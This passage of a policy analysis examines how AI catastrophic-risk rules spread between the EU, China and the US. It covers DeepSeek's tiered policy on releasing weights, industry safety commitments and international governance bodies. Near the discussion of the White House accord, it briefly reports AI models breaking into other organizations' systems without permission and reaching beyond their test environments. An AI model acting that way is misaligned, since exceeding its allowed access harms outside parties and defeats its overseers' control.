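On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on managing "systemic risk." The policy's conditions for publishing weights become stricter as a model nears the global frontier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are nearly the same as the four risks in the EU code.

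The details match too. The table compares DeepSeek's definitions with those in the EU code and in the 2025 version of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The fullest account of DeepSeek's definitions is in Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Point | EU code | DeepSeek's policy | 2025 Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|---|
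| General term | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Frontier risk, with systemic risk as one of four categories |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Biological and chemical |
| Manipulation | Distorting behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting | Manipulating behavior or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion, deception and similar means | Persuasion and manipulation |
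| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | People can't reliably guide, modify or shut down a model | Several separate dangers, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research |
| Where risk comes from | Capabilities, tendencies, and the tools and access a model has | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and deployment setting | Capabilities, source of the threat and deployment setting |

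The match on loss of control is probably not a coincidence, since both texts list the same three abilities in the same order. Liu also reports that DeepSeek warns of AI significantly lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors, a phrase that appears almost word for word in the code. The policy's choice of general term also suggests borrowing. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy gives "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as two common names for the same thing and then adopts the first. It also refers to "high-impact dual-use capabilities," which resembles the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities." According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will test capabilities, tendencies and safeguards separately, much as the code calls for.

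There is also good evidence that the policy has a Chinese origin. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it refers to the "red lines" in version 2.0 of the Concordia and Shanghai framework. None of the press accounts names an EU document as a source. DeepSeek left out radiological and nuclear weapons, as Chinese evaluators often do, although both the EU code and the Chinese government's framework include nuclear weapons.

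DeepSeek's internal decision-making also seems to follow Chinese rules. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Chinese regulations from 2023 require organizations doing ethically sensitive AI research to have such a committee, with the same minimum size. The EU code, by contrast, calls for companies to separate the people who oversee risk from those responsible for managing it. DeepSeek's committee both oversees and carries out the policy, and some of its members come from the product and operations teams. However, DeepSeek does keep its safety evaluators independent of the teams that manage releases.

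The two explanations could both be true if the European definitions reached DeepSeek through Chinese experts. Concordia AI is the obvious candidate for passing them on. A week before the policy appeared, it published an assessment of V4 Pro that also used the term "systemic risk" and covered the same dangers. The EU's AI Office also chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organizations for its 2026 workshop on outside evaluators, so Concordia's staff had reason to know the code well. Version 2.0 of the Chinese framework may also have adopted the code's terms, in which case DeepSeek could have taken them from the framework without consulting any European text.

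DeepSeek may instead have drawn its list of risks from American organizations. METR (2025) published a safety framework built around the same four systemic risks as the EU code, and a sample framework from METR defines all four. DeepSeek had already followed an Anthropic framework in its 2025 tests for harmful answers, tech360.tv reports. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw Chinese and Western commitments becoming more similar six months before the EU finished its code. But American company frameworks rarely list manipulation with the other three risks, so the EU code explains DeepSeek's list better.

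DeepSeek most likely put European definitions into a mostly Chinese structure. That would mean EU ideas about catastrophic risk had reached a Chinese developer, but it would not show that the EU's market or its fines had any effect. DeepSeek may have been preparing for European enforcement, but it may equally have picked the best definitions available. Signing the code, or sending the AI Office a report on a model, would be much better evidence of market pressure. For now, DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins for its most capable models, and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* suggests that European organizations may still have to test the weights themselves.

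Even so, the policy is a change from September 2025, when DeepSeek had reportedly assessed its models for frontier risks but kept the results to itself. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attributed such secrecy to Beijing's caution about how the public would react. If they were right, DeepSeek probably needed at least tacit approval from Beijing to become more open, wherever its vocabulary came from.

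### Pressure to loosen the rules

While other countries were borrowing from the AI Act, the EU was softening it. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In November it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to delay them until December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission presented the delay as simplification that would help European companies compete. The duties for models with systemic risk stayed in place, so the delay is better evidence of the EU's general attitude to AI regulation than of its approach to catastrophic risk.

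The United States has pressed other governments to regulate less. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In a November trade agreement with the United States, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American firms. This pressure has not forced any country to repeal a rule on catastrophic risk. But a government considering such a rule now has to weigh it against the risk of losing access to American chips, and most of the developers the rule would bind are American.

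Inside the United States, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's and New York's laws could lose their force this way, much as California's car rules did. Other states might decide that copying the AI laws isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit.

Some governments have loosened or postponed rules without any direct threat. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the minister later put in charge of AI said he would focus less on regulation and more on economic benefits. Britain repeatedly postponed a promised law on the most powerful models. Argentina's government tried to attract American technology companies by promising light regulation, and Japan advertised itself in similar terms.

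Light rules probably do little to attract frontier developers. These companies need electricity, chips and skilled people, and most are already in the United States or China. A company that moved its headquarters to Buenos Aires would still have to obey the EU's AI Act when it sold a model in Paris. Companies can more easily escape rules that apply where they train models or build data centers, which is a reason to attach safety duties to sales instead. But governments may compete by loosening rules even if companies don't respond, because each government can see what its neighbor has offered but can't easily tell how little the offer achieved.

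States cannot easily learn from each other's results. Europe was already behind in AI before the AI Act existed, but a finance minister elsewhere could still blame its strict rules for its lack of a frontier developer. China also has extensive regulation, yet its developers are only months behind the Americans. The laws on catastrophic risk are too new to have produced much evidence, and when a law prevents a disaster, there is little to observe.

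### How much rivalry contributed

Rivalry between states explains little of the spread so far. New York followed California because it wanted a common American standard where the federal government had set none. South Korea and Vietnam borrowed a ready-made structure from the EU, which is not their main competitor in AI. The companies that carried safety frameworks from one jurisdiction to another were mostly trying to avoid conflicting rules. Competition with American developers for European customers might have contributed if DeepSeek adopted European definitions to protect its access to those customers, but nobody has shown that it did.

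Governments cite rivalry more openly when they decide to regulate less. European officials cited competitiveness when they delayed the AI Act's rules, and American officials cite China when they oppose regulation at home and abroad.

China's policy has followed a similar pattern. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing put economic stimulus first after the release of ChatGPT, when it saw its companies as behind. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave China's leaders new confidence, and they promised to create and improve AI laws, but they also urged local governments to deploy AI faster. The promises still fit the idea that a state accepts safety rules more easily when it is less afraid of losing. If so, a state that catches up with its rival can adopt stricter rules even if neither side gains from being safer, and a new American lead could reverse the effect.

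## What Chinese and Western companies have promised and done

Much of what developers do about catastrophic risk is voluntary, or was when they started. Companies in China and the West have also made joint promises about it, in Seoul in May 2024, in China that December and at the White House in September 2026. Signing is easy, so what the signatories did afterwards is better evidence.

### The Seoul commitments

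The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that made the same promises at the May 2024 summit. Nine were American. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese one, although Singer reports that the organizers had approached others. Four more companies joined later, including 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If no precaution could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

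The companies chose their own thresholds. The text mentions independent evaluators only as one possible source of advice. It appoints nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. A company can withhold details from the public if they are commercially sensitive enough, but it should still share them with its home government.

Ten of the original 16 signatories are among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR later compared. The other six include Zhipu, IBM, Mistral and Samsung. Elon Musk's xAI had a draft framework ready for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety results about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The letter seems to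 be the heaviest penalty any signatory has faced. Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer that does not follow its own published framework.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them, because he finds the wording very close and in places identical. Signatories to both promised to have testers attack their models to find severe dangers, and to be open about what their models can and can't do.

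But the Chinese version replaced the thresholds with fuller promises on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source projects, where Chinese companies compete best abroad. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and saw red lines as too restrictive, only a few years after its crackdown on technology companies had hurt business confidence. A revised version, launched in Shanghai in July 2025, added promises to guard against frontier risks and to cooperate with other countries on safety.

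The Chinese text was weaker than Seoul's, but it had more official backing. CAICT, the state research institute that also runs China's AI safety benchmark, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the work. A company that ignores the commitments risks annoying the ministry that supervises it. The same alliance drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer says this work became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore had reason to expect that voluntary promises would later become law.

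The alliance presented the commitments as a domestic initiative. If the companies had mainly wanted to impress foreign customers, they could have signed the Seoul text, which those customers were more likely to know.

### The White House accord

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

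According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any hacking the model does on its own.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
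4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it says lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with a White House task force in December. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have standards for them to check, and they have no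 deadline for finishing.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't explain what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, give it a narrow question and then advertise a favorable report. The accord does leave this gap, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain business from strict rules on who may audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

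The accord improves on the Seoul text by making an outside check part of the promise. But it leaves out the boldest part of that text, since none of the accord's four layers requires a company to hold back a model it can't make safe.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 at first, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese | 6, all American |
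| Main duties | Set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | Test for severe dangers, disclose abilities and limits, protect data and infrastructure | Set up controls, internal checks, an outside audit and board oversight |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | Yes, in the extreme | No thresholds in the first version | No |
| Who checks | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | The company, with a ministry in the background | An auditor the company hires, and its own board |
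| If a company breaks its promise | No penalty | Possible loss of official favor | No penalty |

The accord followed a series of accidents. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. The *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

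The signatories talked about trust. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they wanted to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." These remarks show that reputation can push companies toward safety. But the companies' own accidents had damaged their reputations, and neither man said that Chinese models were winning customers by being safer.

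### How often developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released from 2021 to September 15, 2026. It could match published results to 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models, about 1% of the total, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the remaining 13, developers had disclosed something about safety, but SemiAnalysis could not match a result to the model.

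The companies may have done tests that they didn't publish. The 3.6% figure exaggerates how rarely Chinese developers publish results for their most powerful models. The count starts in 2021, two years before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 and more than three years before most Chinese developers had promised anything. It also includes many minor models. A developer that published thorough tests of its most powerful model and none for ten smaller versions would score only 9%, although it had tested the model most likely to be dangerous.

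There seems to be no equivalent count for Western developers, but well-known launches from January to August 2025 allow a rough comparison. The American launches were OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro; and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The Chinese launches were DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5.

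| Developer | Launches | Safety results at launch | Results later | No results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four Chinese developers | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The American developers published results at launch for seven of 11 models, and the Chinese developers for none of four. Including later results raises the totals to ten of 11 and three of four. The sample is small, and a different choice of models would change the numbers. Still, these figures suggest that Chinese developers often published something about their main models, but too late to help early customers.

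The contents differed more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards usually included tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese results mainly covered harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are much less informative about catastrophic risk.

American developers also differed in their safety practices. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on those practices. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−. The institute's criteria favor the kind of published policy that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pioneered.

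### What changed in China in autumn 2026

Tencent's system card for its Hy4 model was the biggest break with past practice. Thorbecke describes it as the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent had a lot to lose from an unfavorable finding, so its decision to bring in outside evaluators is better evidence of care about safety than signing a pledge would be.

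Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so even with this precaution, the new model was much better at hacking, and therefore more dangerous, than the one it replaced.

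The method suits an open-weight model because users who leave out the guardrails can't easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. A skilled attacker could train the model on the missing material, but would need data, computing power and time. The method also makes the model less useful for defense.

Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and it released them in stages after security reviews. If early users of a hosted model find a serious problem, the developer can fix it before releasing the weights. Moonshot also waited 12 days after putting Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale before publishing its weights. Neither delay was long enough for much outside testing.

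Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. This is weaker evidence of a change because Alibaba also kept its top "Max" models closed in 2025, when it had an obvious commercial reason to charge for its best model and give away the others.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's December 3 policy applies most directly to the decision to publish weights. The company assesses a model separately for its online service and for release as open weights, because its guardrails aren't included with the weights. Liu reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish will be tested without those guardrails, as an attacker would run it.

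In each area of risk, the policy sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models:

- L1 is for models less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety tests.
- L2 is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyze how close the model comes to its red lines, apply strict precautions and get approval from its ethics committee.
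- L3 is for models that match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its tests show enough of a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. The committee must approve these releases too.

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek says it won't go ahead with the release.

The tiers are based on the reasoning that a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a more capable one. But this also makes the care DeepSeek has to take depend partly on what other developers release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is then in L2. If a careless rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the extra checks, although it is as dangerous as before.

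The same rule can also spread caution from one company to another. If Moonshot's hacking test were used to measure models and Kimi K3.1 Pro were the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek's L1 would end at 81. If Moonshot had left the cyberattack material in, L1 would end at 90.5. Moonshot's precaution would therefore make DeepSeek's rule stricter, with no customer or regulator involved. Since the policy compares models with the strongest anywhere, an American open-weight model could have the same effect.

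Western developers have also made their rules depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public announcement and a judgment that the overall risk would not rise much, whereas the adjustment in DeepSeek's tiers is automatic.

The stricter tiers may apply to few of DeepSeek's models for now. Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous area it tested, which would put V4 Pro in L1. The policy will matter more if DeepSeek catches up. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek has not yet faced that conflict under its new rules.

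If DeepSeek did hold back its strongest weights, that could either speed up the race or slow it down. In Gan's model, developers that publish all their advances immediately slow to the pace they would choose together, because nobody can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its own research adds. When they keep advances secret, they race again. Real developers publish late and keep some work private, so openness slows them much less than in the model. DeepSeek could also withhold weights and still publish its research methods. But withholding dangerous weights to keep them from attackers might also make a lead in AI more valuable.

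### Why Chinese developers became more careful

The companies have said little about their motives, so much of the evidence comes from the order of events. Z.ai announced its delay in August. Beijing released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September, the American companies signed their accord at the end of that month, and Reuters reported the SemiAnalysis count on October 9. These later events can't have caused Z.ai's decision, unless the company knew in advance what the framework would say. They could have influenced Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek, which acted later.

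Z.ai said it took precautions because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Moonshot had a similar reason, since its model's score on the hacking test would have almost tripled in one generation if it had not removed cyberattack material. Both companies acted just before release, and against the ability that had become most worrying. A dangerous open-weight model also threatens Chinese banks and ministries, so a developer could want to restrain it for domestic reasons alone.

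Researchers in China had begun to document other dangers. According to Thorbecke, an AI safety lab in Shanghai, linked to Fudan University, examined five of the leading open-weight models and saw early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Concern about such abilities explains Z.ai's and Moonshot's behavior well, but DeepSeek's less well, because its V4 Pro was still behind the leading models. DeepSeek may have been preparing for stronger models, but it could have done that in private.

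Pressure from Beijing better explains why companies began to publish policies. Framework 3.0 addressed loss of control more explicitly than earlier official guidance, and officials then announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Companies that remembered how the industry pledge of 2019 and 2020 had turned into regulation would expect something similar. Publishing a policy early can also influence the law, since officials often start from what leading companies already do. DeepSeek's ethics committee matches Chinese requirements, which suggests that the company had domestic regulators in mind.

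Official warnings alone had produced little change before, which weakens this explanation. Version 2.0 of the framework discussed loss of control in 2025, but Chinese developers published few safety results in the year that followed. The prospect of a binding law may have prompted the change this time, or companies may have been waiting for a sign that officials would tolerate public discussion of these dangers.

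Imitation explains the form of the new measures. Chinese developers had several tested methods to copy. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and filtered dangerous material on biology from the training data of the open-weight models it published in August 2025. DeepSeek's definitions may come from the EU's code of practice. But most of these methods had been public for a year or more, so their existence can't explain why so many companies adopted them within a few months.

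The best evidence that reputation abroad mattered is what two Chinese companies did after the July tests, in which American and British officials reported gaps in the hacking safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In August Z.ai delayed its next model because of its hacking ability, and in October Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its own model. Both companies acted on the weakness that foreign governments had pointed out. Moonshot also announced the change, which suggests that it wanted credit.

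The same sequence would have occurred if both sides had simply noticed that the models were getting better at hacking. There is also no sign that the companies were losing foreign customers over safety. Chinese models had led OpenRouter's token counts since about May, mainly because of their price. If reputation abroad influenced Moonshot and Z.ai, they were probably more worried about future bans than about lost sales. The US government was already excluding Chinese open-weight models from its export program, and a serious cyberattack using a Chinese model would have strengthened the case for restricting these models elsewhere.

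Consistent with this worry, DeepSeek says it wants to keep the benefits of open weights, such as research and transparency, while managing their risks. That argument could help persuade either Washington or Beijing not to restrict open-weight models, so it's unclear from the statement which government DeepSeek had in mind.

The models' growing abilities probably explain most of the timing, and Beijing's plans probably explain most of the new openness. The methods came from American and European practice. Foreign opinion may have contributed, most plausibly at Moonshot and Z.ai, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any company's decision. This judgment could change if, for example, a foreign contract were found to require a system card like Tencent's, or a Chinese developer were found to apply its precautions only to the version it sold abroad.

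Unlike most of the safety measures that foreign governments have demanded from DeepSeek, these concern catastrophic risk, so it matters more what prompted them. If it was the threat of a Chinese law, the measures could disappear if Beijing dropped the law to help its companies catch up. If Chinese developers are acting because their models have become dangerous, the precautions should grow as the models improve.

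### What American companies did in the same months

A race to the top between China and the United States would also require American companies to respond to Chinese improvements. American companies did delay training for safety reasons in autumn 2026. On November 18, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release and said it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next generation of models from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors.

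These steps come closer to the Seoul promise than the White House accord does, because the companies stopped or delayed development. Anthropic's delay is about as long as competition might allow. By the rough figures given earlier, a two-month delay would reduce an evenly matched developer's chance of leading by about four percentage points.

But the companies had domestic reasons. Their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and some of their own employees thought the strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to launch. Investors were watching too. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. Most of the Chinese measures were too recent to have put American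 developers at a disadvantage, and Chinese models were still too far behind on safety to have done so.

The Chinese companies were not simply responding to the American ones, either. DeepSeek published its policy 15 days after OpenAI's announcement and three days after Amodei's proposal, which left little time to write a policy and set up a committee. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie did respond to the international debate about self-improving AI, but he called for cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world."

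## Competition for allies and for leadership in AI governance

A government can gain influence from AI safety without selling anything. If it hosts a summit, it chooses the guests and drafts the agenda. If it pays for a good testing body, other governments ask that body for advice, and developers may let it examine their models early. If it founds an international organization, its own officials write the first version of the rules. A rival that fears losing influence then has a reason to do the same. This would be a race to the top if each side's efforts also made its AI safer.

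States competing for standing can be rewarded for looking careful, whether or not they are, because a new institution is far more visible than its results. Foreign ministries notice a summit, but few could tell whether it made any AI model safer.

### The Bletchley summit and the testing institutes

Over 15 days in autumn 2023, three governments tried to take the lead in AI governance. On October 18, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. On October 26, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised the world's first AI safety institute, days before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On November 1, as the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American safety institute in a speech in London. ChatGPT had given all three governments domestic reasons to act, but the timing suggests that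 each also wanted other countries to see it as a leader.

China sent a vice minister to Bletchley and signed a non-binding declaration there with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries. The declaration recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The contest then moved to the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build and use AI. The rivalry was polite, and each country joined the consensus on the other's text. But China had responded to a resolution on trustworthy AI by offering help with building and using it, which many developing countries wanted more. According to Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), China and Zambia now lead a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on the subject.

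In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member.

### China's counterpart body

China responded by launching the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Eight Chinese institutions founded it, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the institute that runs China's AI safety benchmark. Its representatives called it China's version of an AI safety institute, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. It also advises the government, though its official status is unclear and its listed address and phone number belong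 to Tsinghua.

CnAISDA can attract participants from other countries. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on how to evaluate frontier AI and whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who helps lead the association, listed long-term loss of control among the main dangers. He argued that countries would build trust through open methods and tests that others can repeat.

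CnAISDA neither tests models itself nor imposes safety requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members test models, as they did before it existed. In 2025 it reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

The association's origin is better evidence for a race to the top than its work so far. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, with little official support. Singer and colleagues think that China's part in the Bletchley summit made the subject respectable at home, and that the founding of the British and American institutes gave these scientists a model to point to. The government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions. If so, its desire for standing led it to give a platform to people who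 were worried about safety for its own sake. These scientists may since have influenced policy, but their influence is hard to separate from the effect of models becoming more dangerous.

### New names in London and Washington

As China was founding a safety body in Paris, its rivals were moving away from the term "safety." The organizers had called the meeting an "Action Summit," and *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell found it "basically a trade show." The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and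 Science, with Britain as coordinator.

Britain still wanted to be seen as a leader in AI governance. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the network would help its members "lead from the front," Elizabeth Greenberg reports for the news site DIGIT. The Trump administration wanted to lead by supplying the technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to applications. Basu adds that the United States had pulled out of two international groups, one on internet freedom and one on helping other countries with cybersecurity, and that its main aim in governance bodies was to counter China.

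However, the new names are a poor guide to what the institutes do. Britain's institute dropped bias and free speech from its remit but kept the risks from chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, which narrowed its focus towards catastrophic risk. The American center also kept those risks in its remit. By May 2026 it had finished more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it could see what the models could do. That month it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

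NIST announced those agreements on May 5, the same day a Chinese vice minister told a UN meeting about his country's role in shaping global frameworks for AI. The United States was testing more of the most dangerous models, although China was talking more about governance.

The United States expanded its testing of AI models as the White House reconsidered its approach, after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) connects the expansion with reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The United States did not expand testing to compete with China for standing. President Trump kept presenting AI as a contest with a single winner. In September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that the German Marshall Fund's *A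 Small Opening for Global AI Safety* contrasts with his administration's firm, though nominally voluntary, reviews of models before release.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest bid for leadership came in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan for governing AI and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

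On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and others joined within weeks. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua. The United States, Britain, Japan and India have not joined, and neither has any member of the EU.

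Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, encourage open-source AI and support the UN's work. Dealing with AI's risks is one of its four purposes, but none of the functions he lists involves testing models or setting a limit on dangerous capabilities, and WAICO has no authority over military AI. Any state can apply to join, whatever it does about safety at home, so outsiders cannot judge from membership how careful a country is.

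The voting rules give smaller states more power than one might expect in an organization that China proposed and will host. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough. China has no veto, but it can still influence decisions because the secretariat will be in Shanghai and because governments and companies can give money if the members approve.

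WAICO may also begin very small. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that a three-member organization could act with only two members present, one voting in favor and the other abstaining. He thinks its future will be in doubt if few of the signatories follow China's example.

### Why China wants to lead

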